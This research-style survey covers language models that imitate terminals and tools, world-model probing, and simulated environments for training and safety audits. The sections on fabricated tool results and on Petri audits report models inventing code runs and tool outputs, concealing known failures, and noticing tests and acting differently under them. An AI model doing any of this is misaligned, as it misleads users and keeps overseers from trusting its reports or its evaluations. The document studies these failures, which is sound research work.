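(*ŝ*ₜ₊₁, *ô*ₜ₊₁) = *H*(*K*, *ŝ*ₜ, *M*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *q*ₜ)

Here *K* is the worldbook, *ŝ*ₜ the stored state, *M*ₜ the history, *a*ₜ the command and *q*ₜ the model's proposal. The program *H* tests the proposed changes on a copy of the state and, if it accepts them, returns the new state and the output. For example, if a user deletes `report.txt`, the state records that the file is gone, so a later attempt to display it should produce an error.

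This program can only check the model's version of the new state against known rules, so it can miss a wrong change that breaks no rule. In Feng and colleagues' Web World Models, the code works out the new state itself.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Trace2Env raised the terminal score on AgentWorldBench from 55.76 to 65.42. Concrete examples from the recorded sessions apparently helped more than the stored state. Removing the stored state lowered the score by only about one point, which is close to the margin of error. The worldbook raised the score by 17.9 points when it included a session on the same task, compared with 3.7 points for other tasks. Only 42 of the 354 samples were in the first group, so they don't account for the whole improvement.

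DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved less, from 60.65 to 64.12, and scored slightly higher, 65.24, with just the worldbook in its prompt. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full system made about five model calls for each output and cost 19 cents, compared with 4 cents for a plain prompt.

### Replaying actions in the real environment

AgentWorldBench can't show how much a stored state helps over a whole session, because it supplies the real history before every prediction. A replay test can. An agent first completes a task in the imagined environment, and the researchers then run the same actions in the real one. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* takes its measures from an earlier paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, *From Word to World* (2026). The main one is

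consistency ratio = success when replayed / success when the agent plays in the real environment

A ratio near one means that working in the simulation cost the agent little.

The researchers used two text games with fixed rules. In ALFWorld, a player moves around a house and does chores. In SciWorld, the player works in a science laboratory.

| Game | Simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed | Ratio |
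|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Plain prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.032 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.914 |
| SciWorld | Plain prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.529 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.706 |

In the plainly prompted version of ALFWorld, the agent completed 97 of 100 tasks, more than in the real game, but almost none of those 97 succeeded in the replay.

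One session shows how this can happen. The agent was carrying a box of tissues and tried to place it somewhere with the verb `put`, which the real game doesn't accept. The plainly prompted model reported that the box was now in place, and all its later output was consistent with this. After Trace2Env correctly reported that nothing had happened, the agent checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found that the right verb was `move`, and finished the task.

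This may explain much of the gap between 97% and 3%. Most ALFWorld tasks end with putting an object somewhere, so a simulator that accepts one wrong verb could cause nearly all of them to fail. The plain prompt included no recordings of the game, while Trace2Env had learned from 40 successful ones. A replay also can't correct a mistake, because it repeats a fixed list of actions. An agent playing the real game would have noticed that `put` didn't work and tried another verb.

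The result still shows that a simulation can be coherent throughout yet almost useless as a guide to the real environment. A user who read only the transcript would probably have preferred the plain version, where more tasks ended well.

A different Wang and colleagues had already used text games to test language models as simulators in 2024. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, they found models without special training unreliable. *From Word to World* examined how faithful simulators are, how they scale and whether they help agents. Saban and colleagues report that it concluded that a simulator's usefulness depends on how complex the environment is and how much of the environment's behaviour the simulator covers. The mistake with `put` was a gap in coverage, and 40 recordings were enough to fix it.

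### Training agents in imagined environments

Companies want simulators mainly for training AI agents. An agent needs a lot of practice, and real environments can be slow to set up, hard to run in large numbers or unsafe to experiment in. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning repeats whatever earns a reward, so in the plainly prompted simulation of ALFWorld it would have learned to use a verb that doesn't work in the real one.

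The Qwen Team's results show that training an agent on imperfectly simulated software tools does not always improve its performance with real ones. After an agent trained on tools simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, its success rate with real tools fell slightly on the Tool Decathlon benchmark, from 32.4% to 31.5%, but rose on MCPMark, from 21.5% to 24.6%.

The team then gave the simulator more detailed instructions, which described the hidden contents of databases and each user's permissions, and specified when to return errors or incomplete results. After training in this simulator, the agent scored 36.1% and 33.8%. The instructions made the facts more accurate and the practice harder, so either change or both could explain the improvement. The team regards a detailed starting state as essential to simulation.

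The simulator's quality mattered in another experiment, where the team trained an agent on 4,000 imagined versions of everyday computer work, such as sorting email and managing files. With Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model with no simulator training, the first score rose to 66.7 and the second stayed near 47.9.

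Simulators did worst at search on AgentWorldBench, yet search produced some of the best training results. To avoid having to imitate the real web, the team built about 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. Qwen-AgentWorld acted as the search engine for these worlds.

The facts existed only in the database, so the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to learn to search. It was also less likely to pick up false beliefs about the real world than if the simulator had invented results about real companies and people. The search results had to agree with the database, but they had to match reality only in how a search engine behaves.

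The team tested the agent on WideSearch, which involves filling in tables with information from the real web. Its F1 score combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries it finds. The agent's F1 for individual entries rose from 34.02 to 50.31, and a much larger agent's rose from 70.11 to 73.98.

Another agent, trained with a real search engine, reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps, compared with 50.3 for the one trained in fictional worlds. This doesn't mean that imagined search is better practice in general, because the team had instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of its short summaries, so the agent had to open the pages. It went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent using real search dropped to 1.5 because the summaries often contained enough information. Shortening a real search engine's summaries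 might give the same benefit.

The Qwen Team also found that training a model to predict environments' responses made the same model a better agent. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult tasks in real terminals, rose from 33.25% to 39.55%, although the training included no practice at carrying out tasks.

In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server was rejecting messages because the recipient's address was not on its list of known recipients. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would fix this, and it tried variations until time ran out. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject the message before checking the route, and it added the address to the list instead. Across many such tasks, the share of its explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

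## When an imagined computer is taken for a real one

Engineers who train agents in a simulator know that a model writes its outputs. Elsewhere, people and models have sometimes taken such outputs for a real computer's and made mistakes as a result.

### A successful ping to Bing

In *Turn ChatGPT into a Linux Terminal and Run Real Commands*, published in Programmer DD, a Chinese developer used a popular terminal prompt and asked ChatGPT for the system's name, its network settings and a `ping` to Bing. The output showed five replies, each after about 15 milliseconds. The developer concluded that ChatGPT could reach the internet in this mode, although OpenAI hadn't yet offered the feature to users, and took the system name as confirmation that ChatGPT ran on Ubuntu.

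Real terminals don't label their output, so a good imitation includes nothing to show that its output is invented. The usual prompt also forbids explanations, which is where ChatGPT would be most likely to mention that it was making things up.

The session did contain clues that the computer wasn't real. ChatGPT gave the network card's hardware address as `xx:xx:xx:xx:xx:xx`, where a real machine prints digits and letters. The standard deviation in the `ping` summary was also wrong, though few readers would recalculate it. ChatGPT reported 0.199 milliseconds, but the five listed times give about 0.17, and rounding can't explain the difference.

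Most people would check by running the command again, but this is a weak test. A real `ping` would probably succeed a second time, and so would an imagined one, because the model can copy the first success. Small differences in the response times don't show whether the `ping` was real either, because real times vary and a model can vary the times it makes up.

Comparing the output with an outside fact works better. Hackaday thought at first that ChatGPT could reach the internet because it appeared to ping the BBC, but changed its mind because the PyTorch version number was months old. A current version number would have been less informative, since a model can guess one. A user who controls a website could put a string of eight random letters and digits on a page and ask the terminal to fetch it. There are about 2.8 trillion such strings, so a correct answer would practically rule out guessing.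 The website's log would also show whether a request had arrived.

### Reports of work that never happened

In May 2024, Nilay Patel, an editor at The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. The Verge's website blocks ChatGPT's browsing tool, so ChatGPT couldn't open the article and invented a summary instead. Willison, in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, wrote that ChatGPT should have told Patel that it couldn't open the page. LangChain's model had similarly invented DeepMind's careers page from its address, but its user had asked for an imitation.

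Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported similar behaviour in April 2025 after testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without any tools. Its researchers and their AI agents held more than a thousand conversations with the model, then used software to search the transcripts for anything surprising. In one conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. In another, it gave a large number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user showed that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error.

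Transluce also found false claims of running code in the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, more often than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents were probing for such claims, so the frequencies don't apply to ordinary conversations.

The researchers suggested several causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no credit for admitting that it can't do something. A model trained to use tools may keep referring to them in conversations where it has none. OpenAI's reasoning models lost access to their private reasoning after each reply, so if a user later asked how o3 had found a number, o3 had no record of how it had done so. This is much like an imagined computer having no record of a file that nobody has opened. o3 could admit this or invent a history that fitted its earlier answer.

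### Measuring invented tool results

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test in which Claude models received 500 requests to run code, read files, use a shell or query a database, with no such tool connected. Earlier models often printed an invented tool call followed by an invented result. This is essentially what ChatGPT did for Degrave, except that no one had asked the Claude models to pretend.

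According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview avoided such inventions on 84.8% of the requests, compared with 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose the requests because Opus 4.6 tended to fail on them, so that model's score is lower than it would be on a random selection.

The software around a model can also cause the problem. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 33,583 records from 13 mostly older agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of the records reported a tool result when the agent had run no tool.

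In Gurram's set-up, the model was supposed to write a tool call, wait for the result and then answer. But the controlling program didn't stop the model after the call. If the model went on to write a final answer, the program accepted it and never ran the tool. LangChain's model had also kept writing past the end of its turn when it typed a `pwd` for its user. Stopping the model after each call would prevent this particular failure.

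These inventions can be hard to spot. Three people judged a sample of the answers against short descriptions of the tasks, and Gurram compared their verdicts with the output of a program that checked which tools had run. In eight of the 18 disagreements, the people accepted a plausible result from an agent that had not run any tools.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what happens when the tool does run but returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 requests for facts held in fictional company systems, such as the balance of a bank account, and made every tool call fail. Their main analysis covers 688 requests the tools should have been able to answer. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or withheld the value for a made-up reason, such as a privacy policy.

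Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies to 14.1% of the requests when its instructions told it to rely on the tool's output. The rate depended heavily on the kind of failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| A server error | 0.0% |
| A timeout error | 0.0% |
| "OK", but with the reply cut short | 3.5% |
| "OK", but with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the requested field | 14.0% |
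| "OK", but with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "OK", but with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", but with the value redacted | 45.3% |

The model passed on any error the tool reported, but when the tool reported success, the model had to work out that something was wrong. The figures for garbled and redacted values may overstate how much it invented, because the researchers also counted replies that repeated the unusable text as the answer.

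They then required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had failed. This cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the tool's output, without giving it a way to declare failure, cut the rate only to 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the wording. The line also helped with the prompts of three existing agent programs, though with one the rate was still 6.1% on the requests held back for testing. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so these results can't show whether the line also makes a model reject good data.

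The same weakness may appear in everyday coding work. yurukusa (2026) collected user reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had invented results in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the reported cases, one failed command had cancelled others running alongside it and left their result slots empty. The reports are unverified, but they resemble the failures in Sethi and colleagues' test. The suggested remedy is to read the file again or rerun the command separately instead of relying on the model's summary.

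False reports seem to be much rarer in ordinary training, where tools usually work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts training episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicts what it did. On tasks shared by all the compared models, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The automatic check flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates may be higher.

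### Safety tests with imagined tools

A model can also be the user of an imagined computer. Anthropic developed and later donated Petri, an open-source program that tests how an AI model behaves in conversations with simulated users and tools. The company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025.

A second model, called the auditor, runs the test from a short description of a scenario. It gives the tested model a job and a set of tools. If the tested model calls a tool to open a file, the auditor writes the file's contents, and Petri returns them as the tool's result. A third model then reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour. Like Degrave at his terminal, the tested model sends commands and reads invented output, but it isn't told that the machine is imaginary.

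The auditor has to keep this machine coherent and sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) lists inconsistent tool responses among the signs that can reveal a test, along with implausible users and obviously planted temptations. For example, the tested model might save a file and then find it missing from the next directory listing, as happened with ChatGPT's listings in 2022. A model that takes this as a sign of a test may behave better than it would in real use. Other signs come from the scenario itself, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing those could defeat the purpose of the test.

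Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be being tested in about 13% of its automated audit transcripts. The figure covers suspicion for any reason, so faulty tool results caused such remarks in at most that share of transcripts. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes these remarks as significantly more frequent than in earlier models.

To make Petri more realistic, Anthropic's researchers rewrote its scenarios with more concrete background, so the auditor had less to invent. They also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Across Claude models, the new scenarios reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative,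 but this didn't necessarily mean their behaviour had improved, because the planted temptations had become so subtle that some models missed them.

Real material also helps, as it did when Trace2Env's model could consult recordings of real sessions. Researchers measure realism by showing a judge one audit transcript and one transcript of real use and asking which is real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the audit about half the time. In Anthropic's tests for cheating on tasks, the judge picked the audit 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% once the auditor was given real instructions, tool definitions and code. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, so the less realistic version of these tests hadn't given a misleading figure.

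*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) places the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages passing between them. The program supplies its usual instructions and tools, while the auditor still controls what the model sees. The researchers combine this with a second method: the auditor drafts a message, the tested model criticizes its realism, and the auditor revises it. Even with both methods, judges pick the audit as real less than half the time.

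Another solution is to use a real computer. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let the auditor connect the tested model to real tools on isolated computers, some of which held copies of the company's own code. When a new file is created on such a machine, it appears in the directory listing because it actually exists. The auditor still has to invent the users and the story, and Anthropic warns that flaws in the isolated computers can also reveal to the model that it is being tested.

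### Whether models register the difference

The same words can be part of a game or a false report. "The program printed 33" was harmless in Degrave's session because he had asked ChatGPT to pretend. If he had asked whether a real program worked, it would have misled him. Programmer DD's case falls in between, since the prompt asked for an imitation but the article wrongly described the result as real. In a Petri test, only the auditor is told that the tools are invented.

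Some reasoning models have evidently made false reports knowingly, though in other cases a model may have lost track of what happened. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a request to o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model noted in its reasoning that it couldn't open web addresses, but it didn't tell the user. Halstead and Westover found a similar mismatch when they asked o3-mini to carry out code exactly as written. Its reasoning showed that it knew it hadn't done the work it claimed to have done.

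Sethi and colleagues' status line provides indirect evidence from a larger sample. Given the same unusable data, Gemini usually identified the failure when it had to report a status, so it must often have been able to detect that the value was missing. But the instruction also listed examples of failure, including redacted and unreadable values. Some of the improvement may have come from these examples rather than from what the model could already detect.

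Anthropic has also looked for the difference inside a model, using a tool that turns internal activations into short written explanations. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It could not run code, but it reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". According to the explanations at those words, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing an account of an experiment.

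In an audit, the same tool found signs that a model suspected it was being tested before it said so. The model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it, and nothing in the conversation mentioned a test. The tool's explanations described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", but the model's visible reasoning did not raise the possibility of a role-play or a test until much later. Counting only the suspicions a model states can therefore miss earlier signs.

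These are individual examples, and the written explanations may be inaccurate. The game example also shows at most that the model registered that nothing had run. Researchers could test whether the model distinguishes a false report from a game by using the same tool on a model that is imitating a terminal at a user's request. Nothing runs in that case either, but the user knows it, so if the model represents the difference, the explanations should also reflect the user's knowledge.

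## What coherence and its failures show about the model

Degrave wrote that ChatGPT seemed to understand how file systems work. The argument behind that impression has three steps:

1. The session stays coherent even when the user types combinations of commands that nobody has typed before.
2. Memorised text alone couldn't produce that.
3. So the model represents something that works like a file system, together with its rules.

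Coherent output could suggest three things about the language model, each a stronger claim than the last. The weakest is that the model tracks particular facts, such as what the user saved in `x`. A stronger claim is that it has general rules for how shells behave, so that deleting a file has the same effect whatever its name or location. The strongest is that it has a single, complete representation of a machine and derives every output from it. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one.

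The first step is only partly true. ChatGPT could have produced much of its coherent output by copying, so the useful cases are those where copying would have given the wrong answer. The LessWrong user's log contains such a case, which is good evidence that ChatGPT could track a fact. Running `flub/z` had printed "go go", but after the user moved the program, ChatGPT correctly reported that `flub/z` didn't exist.

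The same log is mixed evidence that ChatGPT had learned general rules. In a shell, the symbol `|` passes one program's output to another as input. When the user passed the output of `erst`, a command he had made up, to the counting program `wc`, ChatGPT printed three zeros. That is the right count for a command that produces nothing, though a real shell would also have reported that `erst` didn't exist. But when he passed a line of code to the statistics program R, ChatGPT printed an error message that quoted the whole shell command, as if R had received all of it. A model that reliably applied one rule for `|` would have treated only the line of code as R's input.

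There is also evidence that ChatGPT wasn't simulating a complete machine. Early in the session, it refused to let an ordinary user save a file in `/tmp`. Later, the LessWrong user switched from the administrator's account to a new ordinary account, `freddy`. ChatGPT changed the end of the prompt from `#` to `$`, as a real shell does, and then let `freddy` save a file in `/tmp`, although nobody had changed the folder's permissions. Either response was believable by itself, but a single machine wouldn't have given both.

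Newer models can do much better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out a hidden number that had changed 49 times. The second step of the argument needs a different kind of evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI can search ChatGPT's training text for the commands in a session.

### Memorised games and surface statistics

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training a small model on lists of Othello moves they had made themselves. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so one move can change many squares that the list doesn't mention. Similarly, the shell command `mv flub/*` moves every file in a folder without naming any.

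The model, Othello-GPT, was given only the names of the squares where players had put their discs, without a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a version on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On games that did begin with that move, which it could not have memorised, its error rate was 0.02%.

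So a model trained to predict text can go well beyond the sequences it has seen, and the second step of the argument is very plausible for ChatGPT too. But memorisation isn't the only alternative to representing a file system. Sceptics argue that a model may learn "surface statistics", which Li and colleagues describe as a long list of correlations that don't reflect what produces the text. For a terminal, one such correlation might be that the name after `mkdir` usually appears in the next listing, which works even for names nobody has used before. A model with enough such patterns could handle most new sessions and still fail on odd requests, such as displaying some files twice and others once.

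Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, to find out which of these the model had learned. Simple linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, which was hardly better than probes of an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe reduced the error to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25%.

They also changed the activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, although the list of moves was the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares finding the board inside the model to hearing something call out legal moves and then finding that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the game. Changing the activations is like moving a seed and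 hearing the calls change. This result is much harder to explain if the model relies only on correlations between moves.

The linear probes failed because of how the researchers had described the board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that later work found the model records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes can easily read the board when it is described this way. A researcher probing a model for an imagined file system could make the same mistake, so a failed probe would not show that the model has no record of the files.

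Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They reported up to 99% accuracy in a test that uses no labelled boards, and found that the models learned very similar features. They consider this much stronger support for the idea that the models learn the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that Othello-GPT first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Some researchers examined the first step and found a large collection of narrow rules. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule applies only to those squares and is sometimes wrong, but other rules usually correct it.

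This partly supports the sceptics. The model has an internal representation of the board that controls its predictions, but it seems to maintain that representation with hundreds of local rules instead of one general procedure for turning discs over. ChatGPT might have tracked files in a similar way. That would explain why it could keep track of a program that was moved to another folder but couldn't reliably display four one-letter files.

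Othello is also much easier to model than Linux. Its whole state fits on 64 squares, and Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. ChatGPT learned about shells from a small part of its huge and varied training text, and a real computer has far more state than appears in any log.

### Testing for a state from the outside

Researchers can also test for a state without looking inside a model. In the theory of automata, which are simple machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, two histories lead to the same state if nothing that happens afterwards can tell them apart. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, note that once two inputs have reached the same state, any other differences between them no longer matter. For a computer, two histories *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equivalent if

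output(*h*₁, *x*) = output(*h*₂, *x*) for every series of further commands *x*

Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should allow some continuations after one history but not the other.

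"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a variant of Connect Four to show why it isn't enough to check one prediction at a time. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the game and picks columns at random will make a legal choice in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Similarly, since `cp`, `mv` and `rm` normally print nothing, a model imitating a terminal will usually be right if it prints nothing after them, whether or not it has kept track of what they did.

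The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers turned routes between the start and end points of real rides into directions such as east and north, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The researchers also tested Li and colleagues' Othello models, one trained on tournament games and the other on random legal moves.

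| Training data | Legal next move | Same state treated alike | Differences between states found | Valid routes or games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Manhattan, simulated traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Othello, tournament games | 95% | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Othello, random legal moves | 99.99% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

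The taxi models were excellent by the usual measures. They almost always chose a legal turn, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers reconstructed the maps implied by the models' directions, they got streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

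The last column shows the share of trips completed when the researchers gave each of the model's turns a 10% chance of being replaced with another legal turn. A model with a good map could find a new way to the destination, but the one trained on shortest routes completed only 8% of its trips. Even with detours at 1% of turns, it completed only 69%.

The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counted a single disagreement as a failure, so a score of 10% doesn't mean that 90% of the model's predictions were wrong. A good predictor of taxi routes might also have a reason to treat two histories differently. If the driver took a strange route to an intersection, there may be heavy traffic nearby, which affects where the driver will go next.

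This explanation doesn't apply to the model trained on random walks, where there is no traffic to infer. That model still failed for half of the states. When the researchers compared only the next turn, it passed every time, so the failures appeared only in longer continuations.

Language models had similar trouble with a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it judged the sampled next clues the same way in only 21% of cases. The best of the eight models reached 53%. Most of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer reasoning models might do much better.

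The taxi and Othello results suggest that the variety of the training data matters a lot. Random walks and random games include many pointless moves, which show what the rules allow. Taxi drivers and tournament players have goals. People who paste terminal sessions online do too, so they seldom create a file only to delete it, or display the same file twice in one command. A model trained on their logs could have learned how useful sessions normally go and still be unreliable at predicting what the shell would do in other cases.

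### Good predictions and the wrong law

A follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a model falls back on when it has to learn a related task from a little data. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravity gives the force behind these movements, which depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

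*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The researchers then gave the model some examples of the correct forces and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly. When they used software to find formulas that fitted its predictions, they got a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of a cosine and left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds recovered Newton's law every time.

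The researchers also retrained models on Othello to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but their legal next moves frequently matched those on the true board. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. In further tests, the models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result. They changed Othello-GPT's activations and showed that the model uses its internal board to predict moves, the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model also relies on that information when it learns something new, and a model could fail that test while still using its board to predict moves.

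For an imagined computer, the equivalent of "enough of" the board would be enough of the file system to answer the next command. The command `cp a b` copies the file `a`, while `ln a b` gives the same file a second name. `cat b` prints the same text after either command, but if the user then overwrites `a`, the contents of `b` change only if the user ran `ln`. A model that treats `cp` and `ln` as equivalent can answer the first `cat b` correctly, but after the overwrite it will be wrong for one of them.

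Some differences don't matter even in the long run. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if text can't distinguish them. The physical position of a file on a disk almost never affects what a terminal prints, so a model trained on text has little chance to learn it, and learning it would barely improve the model's predictions. Even the strongest version of the argument should therefore require only a machine that is complete in the respects that can affect its output.

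### Creating and deleting a file

Vafa and colleagues' first test is easy to adapt to a shell. The user creates and then deletes the file `a` in one session, and never creates it in another. The user then runs the same commands in both sessions, such as listing the folder, trying to display `a` and creating a new `a`. The researcher compares the outputs or, better, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible output.

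The objection about traffic is weaker here because the user supplies the commands and the model predicts only what the computer prints. The session history should affect that output only through the state it has left the computer in, but there are two complications.

The two histories may reveal different things about an unspecified machine. A user who has created and deleted `a` knows that the folder allows changes and that `a` is gone. A user who has done neither doesn't know whether `a` already exists. The simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* handles this by treating a file missing from its stored state as unknown rather than absent. To make the test fair, both sessions should start by showing that the folder is empty and that the user can write to it.

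The other complication is that creating and deleting a file leaves traces on a real computer. The folder's modification time changes, and the `history` command lists what the user typed. The researcher has to either leave out commands that reveal these traces or count the traces as part of the state and expect different outputs.

The second test needs sessions that look alike but end differently. For example, the user could create `a` and `b` in both sessions, then delete `a` in one and `b` in the other. A model that has learned only that something disappears after `rm` might mix up which file was deleted.

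Another useful test would be to delete `a` and create it again. The file should then exist, just as if the user had created it once. CodeLlama-13B might well fail this test, since it often left out objects that the text had moved from one box to another. McKee and Noever found a similar failure by accident when a folder they had deleted reappeared in a later listing.

If a model passed many such tests, with random file names and long continuations, it would have something that works like a file system, whatever its activations look like. A model that failed some of the tests could still be tracking particular files correctly.

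### A machine made of text

The argument from coherence concerns a machine inside the network, but on another reading most of the machine is in the transcript. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed in 2022 that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator, and Shanahan and colleagues took up the idea. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which are the same everywhere, though what happens depends on the situation. For the model, the situation is the text so far. Janus calls the people and things that the text depicts simulacra.

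A simulacrum doesn't have to be a character. A language model can continue both terminal logs and conversations, just as physics governs both rocks and people. Degrave's terminal was a simulacrum even though it had no personality or goals, and so was the Assistant, a character he found on the terminal's imaginary internet.

On the simulator reading, the simulation consists of adding text to the transcript step by step. The reading leaves open how the network chooses each addition, without implying that it runs a small computer internally. There is still reason to expect the network to learn general rules, because a rule that covers many cases is a more compact way to predict text than a list of the cases, so training should favour the rule. But the taxi models show that a model can get far without a good set of rules, at least when its training data covers mostly sensible routes.

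The comparison with physics also implies that one bad terminal session shows only what the model produced from that transcript. A student's failed algebra exam doesn't show that the laws of physics prevent passing, since another student governed by the same laws may pass. A different prompt might have produced a better machine, and the LessWrong user's session improved after he opened an administrator's shell. But an advocate of this view could blame any failure on the prompt, so a fair test has to fix a set of prompts in advance.

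Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as playing a role, like a performer in improvised theatre who makes up the part while playing it instead of studying it beforehand. At any moment, many characters are compatible with the conversation, and each reply rules some out. On this view, an imagined computer never becomes one complete machine, because the contents of an unopened file remain undecided, like the object in a game of twenty questions when the answerer hasn't chosen one.

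This counts only against the strongest version of the argument. Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether simulacra are represented inside the network. A model could make up a file's contents when the file is opened and still keep an accurate record of the files it has already shown. Othello-GPT never had to make anything up, because the list of moves determines the whole board.

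Some factual errors can also be understood as role play. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. If it names France as the champions, it gives the answer a well-informed person would have given in 2018. Similarly, an imagined computer that reports an old software version may be a good imitation of a computer from an earlier year.

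### A person pretending to be a computer

The LessWrong commenter who compared ChatGPT to a friend without notes called the session role play, but meant it more literally than Shanahan and colleagues do. If ChatGPT was playing a person who was playing a computer, its mistakes should resemble those of someone relying on memory and some knowledge of Linux, whereas if it was continuing a terminal log directly, they should resemble errors in predicting logs.

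There is some evidence for each. In McKee and Noever's sessions, ChatGPT responded to `exit` by explaining that it was an artificial intelligence, and it warned about data loss when told to delete files. Terminals don't do this, but a cautious person pretending to be one might.

Other outputs differ from what a friend playing a computer from memory would write. When the LessWrong user copied 15 characters with `dd`, ChatGPT reported that this had taken 6.2468e-05 seconds, at a speed of 0.2 kilobytes per second. A friend would be unlikely to invent a time with five significant digits, but such times are common in logs. ChatGPT reproduced the form of a real report, but its numbers didn't agree, since 15 bytes in that time is about 240 kilobytes per second, more than a thousand times the speed it gave.

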